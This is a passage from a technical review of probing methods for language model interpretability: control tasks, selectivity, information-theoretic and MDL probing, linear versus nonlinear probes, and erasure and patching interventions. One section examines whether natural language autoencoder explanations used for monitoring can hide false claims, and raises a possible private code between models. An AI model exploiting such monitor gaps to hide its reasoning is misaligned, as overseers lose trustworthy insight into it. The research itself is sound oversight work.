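| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe on the first layer is 0.6 points more accurate, but the probe on the second layer is 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that word identity is a strong clue to part of speech and is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore come from word identity and not from a better representation of grammar. The same argument applies when the second layer is compared with the untrained network: its accuracy is only slightly higher, but its probe has much less word identity to rely on.

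From the first layer to the second, accuracy on part-of-speech tagging did not improve, and selectivity rose only because control accuracy fell by 6 points. A layer could gain selectivity this way just by losing information about word identity, so the higher selectivity does not show that the second layer represents parts of speech better. The pattern was also weaker on dependency edges, where the bilinear probe was 5.2 points less accurate on the second layer and no more selective (6.2 against 6.7). The MLP's selectivity on that task rose only from −1.0 to 1.4.

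### Control accuracy depends on the representation too

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as learnable only by the probe, which suggests that control accuracy measures the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. If control accuracy came only from the probe, it should stay about the same when the network's weights are random.

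They compared two ordinary probes with one of their own that has no separate classifier. Their own probe gives GPT-2 the sentence and the word in question as text, preceded by 200 learned vectors, and takes the model's next-token prediction as the answer, with one token added for each tag. Training adjusts only the 200 vectors. Always giving the most common label is 12.6% accurate on the real task and 6.6% accurate on the control.

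| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real | Trained GPT-2, control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell for all three probes when the weights were random, by 13 points for the linear probe and 67 for the prompt. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can pick out individual words from the representation. Selectivity and the random-network test also lead to different conclusions about the prompt. The prompt has the lowest selectivity of the three, which would make it the least trustworthy. But it learns almost nothing on the random network, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that its 94.3% reflects what GPT-2 learned in training.

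This objection is strong against treating control accuracy as a property of the probe. It is weaker against Hewitt and Liang's own use of the measure, since their comparison of ELMo's layers relies on control accuracy changing with the representation. They also compared probes on one fixed representation, where differences in control accuracy do reflect the probes. The prompt is a harder case because its learned vectors change what GPT-2 computes in every layer, instead of reading fixed activations. GPT-2 may therefore be doing much of the memorising.

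A probe's margin over an untrained network also depends on which parts of the network are untrained. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, words were easier to identify from the untrained layers than from trained ELMo, whereas in GPT-2 random weights made words harder to identify. The difference probably arises because the ELMo baseline kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters.

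### When a property doesn't belong to the word

Control tasks give each word a fixed label, so they suit properties that depend mostly on the word itself. Many other properties vary with the sentence. For example, the same noun may be the subject of the main clause in one sentence and sit four levels down in the syntax tree of the next.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for 12 properties on two small Transformers, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points during training. Two of the properties were a word's distance from its grammatical parent, divided into nine categories, and its depth in the tree, divided into twelve. For both, selectivity was negative at every point in both models. The probes learned the random word labels better than the distances and depths because word identity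 is easy to read linearly from the residual stream.

Activations can hold information about distance or depth even when selectivity is negative. Selectivity for both properties rose steadily as the models trained, while the control scores barely changed, so the probes were getting better at the real task. Selectivity is the difference between scores on two tasks of different difficulty, and its sign depends on which is harder. Comparing selectivities between tasks is risky for the same reason. Hewitt and Liang's dependency control has only three rules to memorise per word, while their tagging control has 45 labels, which may explain some of the low selectivities for dependency edges.

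The opposite problem arises when no word appears in both the training and test data. For five properties based on how often words and word sequences occur, Wang and colleagues kept test sequences out of the training set. Random labels learned in training were then useless at test time, and the control probe's $R^2$ fell below zero. Subtracting this negative score made selectivity higher than the probe's own score, so selectivity no longer corrected for anything.

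*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) omits control tasks because its linear probes, which predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word, are tested only on words absent from the training data. A word's letter counts do not depend on context, so a probe could memorise them for its training words, but this would not help it on the test words.

The split prevents whole-word memorisation, and it is a more direct safeguard than subtracting a control score. But a probe could still learn from parts of words, because tokenisers break long words into pieces and different words can share a piece. The whole-word probes read the activation at the last piece, so they might learn that words ending in a certain piece tend to contain a certain letter more often. Datta and colleagues also ran probes on single tokens, with no token shared between the splits,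 and these probes could not learn from shared pieces.

For properties that depend on context, a better control task assigns random labels based on whatever shortcut the probe might use. Wang and colleagues did this for a probe that predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural from the text before it. In all their sentences, at least one noun of the opposite number stands between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet". They assigned the random labels based on the last token before the verb. They also found that this token alone predicted the real labels 84.7% of the time, compared with a baseline of 66.9% for always giving the more common label. The probe on Pythia-410M reached about 93%, so the last token could account for about 18 of the 26 points by which the probe beat the baseline.

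### Controls for position and surface wording

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought), a probe can read the activation at each token it writes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied each of these activations into a run in which the same model had to answer the same question immediately, overwriting the activation at the last token of the prompt. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly. Averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, 17% of activations were recovering in Llama-3.1-8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. They then trained a linear probe for each task to predict the label.

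Here the shortcut is position. Activations from early in the chain are recovering more often than later ones, so a probe that reads off how far the chain has got could predict the label without detecting anything about the solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two kinds of control probe:

- The origin control gives every position in the chain one random label, which all activations at that position share. It is the same construction as Hewitt and Liang's, with positions in place of words, and it measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for positions.
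- The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at the same position. Every position keeps its true success rate, so a probe can still learn that early positions do better, and nothing else about the labels is left to learn.

In Llama, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control. In Qwen, the averages were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. The within-position control is more informative because it estimates how much position could have contributed to the real probes' scores, which is about 0.05 above chance. The real probes outperformed this control on all 25 tasks in both models, but in Qwen the probe for judging what caused an event had an AUROC of 0.524, only 0.04 above the control. Neither control rules out other shortcuts, such as whether the activation comes from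 a number or a full stop.

When a probe trained on one task is tested on another, an origin control is meaningless because the random labels for positions in the two tasks are unrelated. The within-position control still works, and it scored barely above chance (0.518 and 0.507). The real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.145 in Llama and 0.123 in Qwen, so some of what they detect is common to different kinds of reasoning.

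Shortcuts are harder to rule out when the two classes are two collections of text. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) wanted to detect contamination, meaning that a benchmark's test questions were in a model's training data. The idea is to train a probe to separate the suspect questions from similar questions that the model can't have seen. But the two sets will also differ in topic, length and style, and a probe may use any of these differences. Random labels don't measure how much they help, so Braun added a rival classifier that used only features of the text that don't depend on the model having seen it. These were averaged token embeddings, short character sequences, statistics such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model gives the text.

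Subtracting the rival classifier's accuracy from the probe's, as with selectivity, can falsely indicate contamination when the rival has many input features. Braun tested this method on simulated activations with no contamination, using a statistical test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The false alarm rate was 3% when the rival had 96 features, as many as the activations had coordinates, but 53% with 400 features and 99% with 1,200. A rival with more features has more to learn from the same number of examples, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better by comparison.

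Hewitt and Liang's subtraction avoids this problem because the real and control probes have the same form and take the same activations as input. A text-only baseline isn't matched to the probe in this way, so the probe's margin over it partly reflects how efficiently each one learns.

Braun's remedy is to compare layers instead. The rival's accuracy $R$ is the same whichever layer the probe reads, so if $a_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and the weights $w_\ell$ add up to zero, then

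$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(a_\ell - R) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\, a_\ell,$$

and the rival drops out. The test then asks whether the probe gains accuracy at certain depths. Surface differences can also become easier or harder to read with depth, so he estimates that effect by splitting the unseen questions into two groups that differ on the surface, and subtracts it. In simulations this kept false alarms near 5%.

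The method didn't work well enough on real Pythia models. The estimated correction varied more from split to split than the result it was supposed to correct. When Braun accounted for that variation, the p-value of one apparently significant finding rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method found no contamination anywhere, even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions.

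Random assignment is a better solution where researchers control the training. In their training-order experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues randomly assigned facts to training stages. The groups did not differ systematically in wording, so a rival classifier could not use wording to tell them apart.

### Decoders that are themselves language models

Some researchers now replace the probe with an activation verbaliser, a language model that describes an activation in words. A verbaliser can answer open-ended questions, whereas a probe only chooses between labels fixed in advance. But a verbaliser has far more capacity than any probe discussed so far, and it can draw on facts learned in its own training. For example, given an activation from the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a verbaliser might report that the activation is about Texas. The activation may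 encode Texas, or it may encode only Dallas, with the verbaliser inferring Texas from what it learned in training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods for describing activations in words. Patchscopes inserts a single activation from the target model into a second run of a language model, with a prompt asking what the activation is about. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of every token into a second model trained to answer questions about them. The benchmark, also used in earlier work on both methods, consists of questions about simple facts in six categories, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

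The baseline was the same language model, given the original text and the question but no activations. For Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 0.64, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes at 0.38. For Ministral-8B it averaged 0.68, against 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. LIT beat the baseline in some categories, such as athletes' sports with Llama (0.84 against 0.76). Still, a model can score well on this benchmark without access to the target's activations. This is mainly a limitation of the benchmark, since a verbaliser that did read the facts from the activations could get the same score.

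Li and colleagues next tested whether a verbaliser could recover the input text. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This scored higher than LIT in four of the six categories, in some cases only slightly, and 0.08 lower in the two about athletes. The activations therefore contain enough of the input for a verbaliser to answer by recovering the text, much as an MLP probe can identify a word and look up its tag.

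The verbaliser and the target must have different knowledge for an experiment to separate the two sources. When Li and colleagues set this up, the verbalisers' answers often came from their own knowledge instead of the target's. Using an unrelated verbaliser does not easily solve this problem, because it can score much lower. With LIT and activations from Llama, a Ministral verbaliser scored 0.00 to 0.20 across the six categories, while a Llama verbaliser scored 0.41 to 0.84.

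Natural language autoencoders are designed to tie the description more closely to the activation. One model writes an English explanation of an activation, and another rebuilds the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector points in nearly the same direction as the original, so an explanation unrelated to the activation would score badly. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that this doesn't require every statement in the explanation to be true. The explanation only has to contain enough to rebuild the vector, and training never compares it with a slightly different, false one.

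He tested one publicly released pair, using its own rebuilding model to compare explanations. The model rebuilt an activation from each candidate explanation, and the explanation whose activation was closer to the original won. The correct explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of activations from other conversations. Against versions of itself with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of the time (sample of 35, standard error 6.7 points), where chance is 50%. The false claims were about what the conversation contained, which is easier to check than a claim about what the model intends.

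The sample is small, and the test assumes the original explanation is true, so errors in it could have made the comparison harder. But the judge could compare each candidate with the activation itself, which a human overseer couldn't do. A private code, in which the two models used words in ways only they understood, seems an unlikely cause. When an unrelated model rewrote the explanations with the same meaning, they lost only 2.1% of the distance to an explanation of a different activation. The more likely cause is that changing one claim barely moves the rebuilt vector, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that any particular detail is right.

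## Information present versus information easy to extract

Control tasks are based on the assumption that a probe can succeed either by reading a property from the activations or by learning it from the labels, and that only reading shows anything about the network. "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (Pimentel et al., 2020) argues that there is no difference between the two. If this is right, we already know how much an activation encodes about a sentence without training a probe.

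### The argument that activations hold what the sentence holds

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much an activation reduces uncertainty about a property. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, the average number of bits that an ideal code needs per label:

$$H(T)=-\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t).$$

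In their English data, a word's part-of-speech tag has an entropy of 3.61 bits. With $T$ for the property and $R$ for the activation, the mutual information is

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R),$$

where $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the activation. Nobody can calculate that remainder exactly. But a probe's expected log loss can't be lower than it, so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and better probes give tighter bounds. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however large, which contradicts Hewitt and Liang's advice to restrict it.

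Their next result makes the probe unnecessary. It follows from three premises about a sentence $S$ and its activations $f(S)$:

- The activations are a function of the sentence.
- Applying a function can't add information about a property. This is the data-processing inequality, $I(T;f(S))\le I(T;S)$.
- Different sentences have different activations, so some inverse function $f^{-1}$ turns the activations back into the sentence.

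Since $f^{-1}$ is also a function, the inequality applies to it too:

$$I(T;S)=I\big(T;f^{-1}(f(S))\big)\le I(T;f(S))\le I(T;S).$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. The activations hold exactly as much information about grammar, or anything else, as the sentence does.

### Do the premises hold?

Activations are a function of the input, but in a model that can't attend to later words, the activation at "love" in "love is blind" can't contain the information those words give about its grammar. Pimentel and colleagues worked with BERT, which attends in both directions, so this limit doesn't apply to their model.

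They called the premise that different prompts produce different activations mild and did not test it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has since proved it for Transformers that read left to right. The squared distance between two different prompts' final activations is a very smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation hits with probability zero. Some choice of weights always separates the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere. The paper also proves that, with probability one, gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

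They then compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model they tried. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also recovered the exact text of 100 twenty-token prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small.

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded Llama-3 and Qwen activations and checked whether any sampled prompts ended up with identical ones. He found none at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The premise therefore holds quite well in practice.

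Nikolaou and colleagues' proof also covers an untrained Transformer with random weights, so its activations hold everything in the prompt too. If "encoding" a property means having this mutual information with it, then a random network encodes grammar as fully as a trained one, and so does the raw text.

Mutual information measures what could be inferred by an ideal observer who already knows the true relation between inputs and labels. Such an observer can get from "Dallas" to "Texas" without the model. By this measure, what a model learns in training therefore adds no information about the labels, even though most people who probe a model want to find out what it has learned.

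### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues proposed their own baseline, the control function, which transforms the activation instead of the labels. Theirs discards context: it identifies the word an activation belongs to and substitutes a fixed vector for that word. The gain is the information lost in doing so,

$$\mathcal{G}=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))=H(T\mid c(R))-H(T\mid R),$$

and by the data-processing inequality it can't be negative.

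Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain from using BERT's activations instead of fixed word vectors in 11 languages, training 50 MLP probes for each estimate and keeping the best. On English part-of-speech tags, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remained with the fixed vectors and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. In Turkish, 0.23 bits remained with the fixed vectors and 0.36 with BERT, a gain of −0.13 bits. The gain was positive in only five of the 11 languages. The true gain cannot be negative, and they attributed the negative estimates to limited training data, which left the probes on BERT further from the ideal predictor than the probes on fixed vectors. If so, the probes measured both how much information each representation held and how easy the tags were to learn from it.

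With perfect probes, the gain would measure how much the rest of a sentence reveals about a word's tag beyond the word itself. As Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, that would be a fact about language, not about BERT. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) includes a proof that control functions and control tasks are equivalent as long as the control is random, so the choice between them matters less than the dispute suggests.

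### Usable information

The main reply to the argument is that probing measures how easily a property can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this as a reasonable goal and called for a rigorous definition. Two of them offered one a year later in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021), which replaced the ideal observer with one who learns from a limited number of examples. For such an observer, processing can add information, and extra input can make predictions worse. With very little labelled data, their probes overfitted and predicted worse from BERT's activations than a simple distribution over the labels did.

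Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to an observer with limited computation. In their example, an intercepted message in code carries as much Shannon information about the enemy's plans as the decoded text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing about those plans from it.

To define usable information, we first choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The family must let a predictor ignore its input. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected log loss that any member achieves, and usable information is how much the input $X$ lowers that loss for predicting $Y$:

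$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the predictor gets no input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, the measure is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information, just as decoding the message makes its content usable to the reader. A network's layers can therefore add usable information even though they only transform the text.

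We can estimate usable information as the held-out loss of the best constant guess minus that of a probe given the activation. *Conditional probing* (2021) adapts this to measure what an activation adds to a baseline, such as the word's own embedding. One probe gets the baseline and the activation side by side, and the other gets the baseline and a vector of zeros. The difference in their performance corresponds to Pimentel and colleagues' gain, but for a probe of limited power.

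The definition leaves the choice of family to the researcher, so two people who choose different families can get different answers from the same activation without either making a mistake.

### Minimum description length probing

A related measure is the effort needed to learn a property. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both use a probe that gives the correct label $y_i$ the probability $p(y_i\mid x_i)$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$ bits, but Bob also needs the probe to decode it.

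In the online code, Alice never sends it. She sends a first block of labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train an identical probe on that block. She uses this probe to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1<\dots<t_S=n$, the total is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

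Suppose Alice has 16 yes-or-no labels, which take 16 bits uncompressed, and sends them in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. With one representation, the probe trained on the first 4 labels gives each correct answer in the next block a probability of 0.9, and the probe trained on the first 8 gives 0.95 in the last block. The total is $4+4(0.152)+8(0.074)\approx5.2$ bits. With another representation, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, and the total is $4+4(1)+8(0.322)\approx10.6$ bits. If probes trained on all 16 labels were equally accurate in both cases, their accuracy would not show this difference in codelength.

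Codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels given the representations, can separate cases that accuracy does not separate well. Voita and Titov trained a large MLP probe on ELMo's word vectors. It was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random word labels (96.3%) than on real part-of-speech tags (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real tags took 173. In a separate experiment on ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% when the recurrent layers had random weights, while the codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

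Codelength and selectivity also rank ELMo's layers differently. The first layer gives shorter codes for part-of-speech tags than the second (96 kilobits against 115), but the second has higher selectivity. A short code shows that tags are easy to learn from a layer, perhaps partly because words are easy to identify there. Codelength doesn't correct for this unless researchers compare it with a control. It also depends on the type of probe, although Voita and Titov found that it ranked real and random labels the same way across ten combinations of MLP size and depth. Accuracy on the word vectors ranked them wrongly in eight of the ten.

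### When the label is a product

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is their product. An MLP probe with two hidden neurons can classify all four points correctly, as in the earlier example that introduced MLP probes. A linear classifier can classify at most three correctly, for instance by predicting "positive" only when $a+b>1$.

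The activation determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The usable information for linear probes is 0, even though a linear probe can reach 75% accuracy. Neither coordinate correlates with the label, so the linear probe with the lowest log loss has zero weights and gives each label a probability of 0.5 at every point. The usable information for small MLPs is 1 bit.

Now let a later layer write the product into a third coordinate:

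| Measure | Activation $(a,b)$ | Activation $(a,b,ab)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Best linear accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| Usable information, linear probes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Usable information, small MLPs | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Online code for 1,000 labels, linear probe | about 1,000 bits | far fewer |
| Online code for 1,000 labels, small MLP | far fewer | far fewer |

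Whether the first activation encodes the product depends on the definition of "encodes", but there is a good reason to say that it encodes only $a$ and $b$. Four points have 16 possible labellings, and an MLP with enough neurons could learn any of them from the same two coordinates, so its selectivity would be zero. The third coordinate is evidence that the network has combined $a$ and $b$, whereas the MLP's success on the product shows only that both are present.

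The same problem arose with a real network. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small Transformer trained only to continue lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. MLP probes could read the state of the board from its activations, but linear probes did poorly, which suggested a non-linear encoding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by whether it was black or white.

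| Probe at its best layer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Most common state of each square, no activations | 61.8 |
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0 |
| MLP: black, white or empty | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6 |

A disc's colour is a product of the kind above. If "mine" and "black to move" are each $+1$, and their opposites are $-1$, then their product is $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one. The activations do determine the colour, as the MLP probe indicated. But the network linearly represented whether each disc was "mine" or "yours", and the probe itself had to combine this with whose turn it was. Adding the "mine" and "yours" directions to the activations changed the network's predicted moves as the new labels would suggest.

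### Should probes be linear?

The main case for linear probes comes from the architecture. Attention heads, MLP layers and the unembedding all begin by rescaling the residual stream and multiplying it by a matrix, so a later component can extract in one step anything a linear probe can read. A linear probe is also too simple to do much computation of its own. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the many matrix multiplications may bias training towards linear representations, since the network can manipulate these with little distortion.

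A linear probe can miss information that an MLP layer can extract, because the layer applies a non-linear function straight after its first matrix and so can compute the product of two features. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that a probe should have the same form as the component whose access to information it is meant to measure. A linear probe with a softmax then matches the model's final step, but a probe similar in form to an MLP layer is a better match for activations that an MLP layer will read next.

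A linear probe can also recover variables from an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two hidden variables through a fixed set of random cosine functions and then through an MLP with random weights. Once the MLP was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network. When the variables were instead used to predict the activations, they explained about 20% of the variation in the random network and 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights. This second test is stricter than most probing studies need, since a language model may use a variable that accounts for little of the variation. But the probe's success on the random network shows that linear probes need a random-weights baseline as much as MLP probes do.

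Even a product of two features can be linearly readable when the activation has many coordinates. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network in which a feature and its exclusive-or with another feature can each be read along a single direction. The exclusive-or can be written as a product if the features are coded as ±1. The weights for reading the feature were at most 4, while those for the exclusive-or were as large as 13.3. Regularisation penalises large weights, so a regularised probe will tend to find the single feature more easily, although both count as linearly decodable.

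Evidence from 2026 suggests that much of what language models represent is close to linear, with exceptions. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 combinations of a model and a task. Applying the model's own unembedding matrix to its intermediate activations recovered the answer in 61 of them, and a version with rescaled coordinates worked in one more. A two-layer MLP probe recovered the answer in five of the remaining ten, and no method worked in the other five. Neither of the simpler methods is a linear probe trained for the task, so in the five cases where only the MLP worked, the answer may be stored linearly along directions that the unembedding doesn't read. The MLP's accuracy also had to be compared with a control. On a task about the colours of objects, it put the right answer in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but it did at least as well with shuffled labels in every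 model.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that almost certainly not every feature is a direction, though many are well approximated by one. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) treats the practical question as which non-linear probes to allow, since a probe that can fit any function is no better than the unrestricted MLPs that Hewitt and Liang warned about. *Pareto Probing* (2020) avoids choosing one type of probe by reporting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity. For the product of $a$ and $b$, that would mean reporting 75% for linear probes and 100% for probes with two or more hidden neurons.

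## Decodable information versus information the model uses

A probe may beat every baseline at decoding a property that does not affect the model's output. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(a,b)$, and the rest of the network computes its answer from $3a$ alone. A probe for $b$ can be perfectly accurate, yet changing $b$ from 1 to −1 does not change the answer. Real layers can also have directions that do not affect their output, because their input matrices map those directions to zero.

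Other reasons are less clear-cut. A word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so a probe for position could succeed in a model that relies only on role. A property may be readable at one token while the model produces its answer at another. The model may also use the property but give something else more weight. Researchers mostly use three kinds of intervention to tell these cases apart.

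### Erasing, steering and patching

To erase a direction, a researcher fits a probe at some layer, scales its weights to a vector $\hat w$ of length one, and subtracts each activation's component along it:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

With $h=(2,1)$ and $\hat w=(0.6,0.8)$, the component of $h$ along $\hat w$ is 2, and subtracting it leaves $h'=(0.8,-0.6)$, which the probe scores as 0. The model then runs its remaining layers on $h'$. If performance falls more than it does after erasing random directions, the later layers were using something along $\hat w$. If performance doesn't change, the model may not need the property, but this follows only if the erasure removed the property.

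Steering pushes the activation along a direction $d$ instead, often by a set fraction $\alpha$ of the activation's length:

$$h' = h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

In the same example, steering along $\hat w$ with $\alpha=0.4$ gives about $(2.54,1.72)$ and raises the probe's score from 2 to 2.89. If the output changes as predicted, the direction can influence the answer. But a large push along a direction the model hardly uses on ordinary text may also produce the predicted change, and a direction's effect can reverse during a conversation.

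Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. Datta and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" (the clean prompt) and "The number of a's in ada is" (the corrupted one). They ran the clean prompt and saved its activations. Then they ran the corrupted prompt, overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart. They measured the model's preference $\Delta$ for the clean prompt's answer as that answer's score minus the average score of the two strongest alternatives, and calculated

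$$\text{restoration}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If $\Delta$ is 2 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 0.5 after patching, the restoration is 0.5, meaning that patching that one activation recovers half of the difference between the two runs. This result shows where information that affects the output is located, but not what that information is, because the activations for "apple" and "ada" differ in many ways besides letter count. Linking the effect to a probed property requires prompts that differ only in that property, or a patch restricted to the probe's direction.

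### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) combined probing with erasure in *Amnesic Probing*. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final-layer activations, removes the directions it used, and repeats this with a new classifier until none does noticeably better than always giving the most common label. They then used BERT to predict words from the remaining activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

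BERT predicts about 94% of the words correctly without any intervention. These figures come from the setting in which BERT's input includes the word it has to predict. All the figures except the direction counts are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
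| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity label | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy did not predict how much removing the probed information hurt word prediction, and the rank correlation between the two was close to zero (p = 0.87). For example, a probe identified the start of a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, yet removing that information didn't hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this experiment did not test.

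Six properties are too few to show that there is no correlation. The properties also differ in how many directions INLP removes, because each round removes up to one direction per label. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations destroys nearly all the information in them, and removing random directions instead was almost as harmful.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them, so the results could not show that BERT used either. The paper then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per label, from the average of all other activations to the average for that label. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5% without dependency labels, 65.4% without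 the 45 tags and 86.9% without the 12 tags, while removing as many random directions left it at about 94%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results. BERT therefore uses these properties in its final layer, but far less than the INLP figures suggest.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) finds that every leading intervention it tests faces some trade-off between removing a property completely and leaving other information intact. Changing a property's value was more reliable than deleting the property.

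### Removing one direction and fitting the probe again

Many researchers still erase only the probe's own direction, which takes no extra training. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether this removes the property. Jiang trained 60 small networks, four for each combination of five architectures and three tasks. The architectures were a Transformer, two older recurrent designs and two versions of Mamba, which carries a running state forward instead of using attention. One task was parity, which requires keeping track of whether a string so far contains an odd number of 1s. In each network, Jiang fitted a linear probe for the correct answer, erased its direction, and trained a new probe on the erased activations. In 58 of the 60, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

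Suppose an activation stores a property $y$ twice, as $(y,y)$, and a probe reads the first coordinate. Erasing that coordinate leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second. The model's accuracy collapses if the later layers read the first coordinate and stays the same if they read the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs $y$, because the activation still contains $y$ after the erasure.

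Jiang next used INLP to erase up to 100 of the 128 dimensions, and compared the drop in accuracy with that from erasing random subspaces of the same size. On parity and on a task about combining permutations, erasing one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Erasing the larger subspace removed 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces removed at most 3.9%, so the small drops from erasing one direction had been badly misleading.

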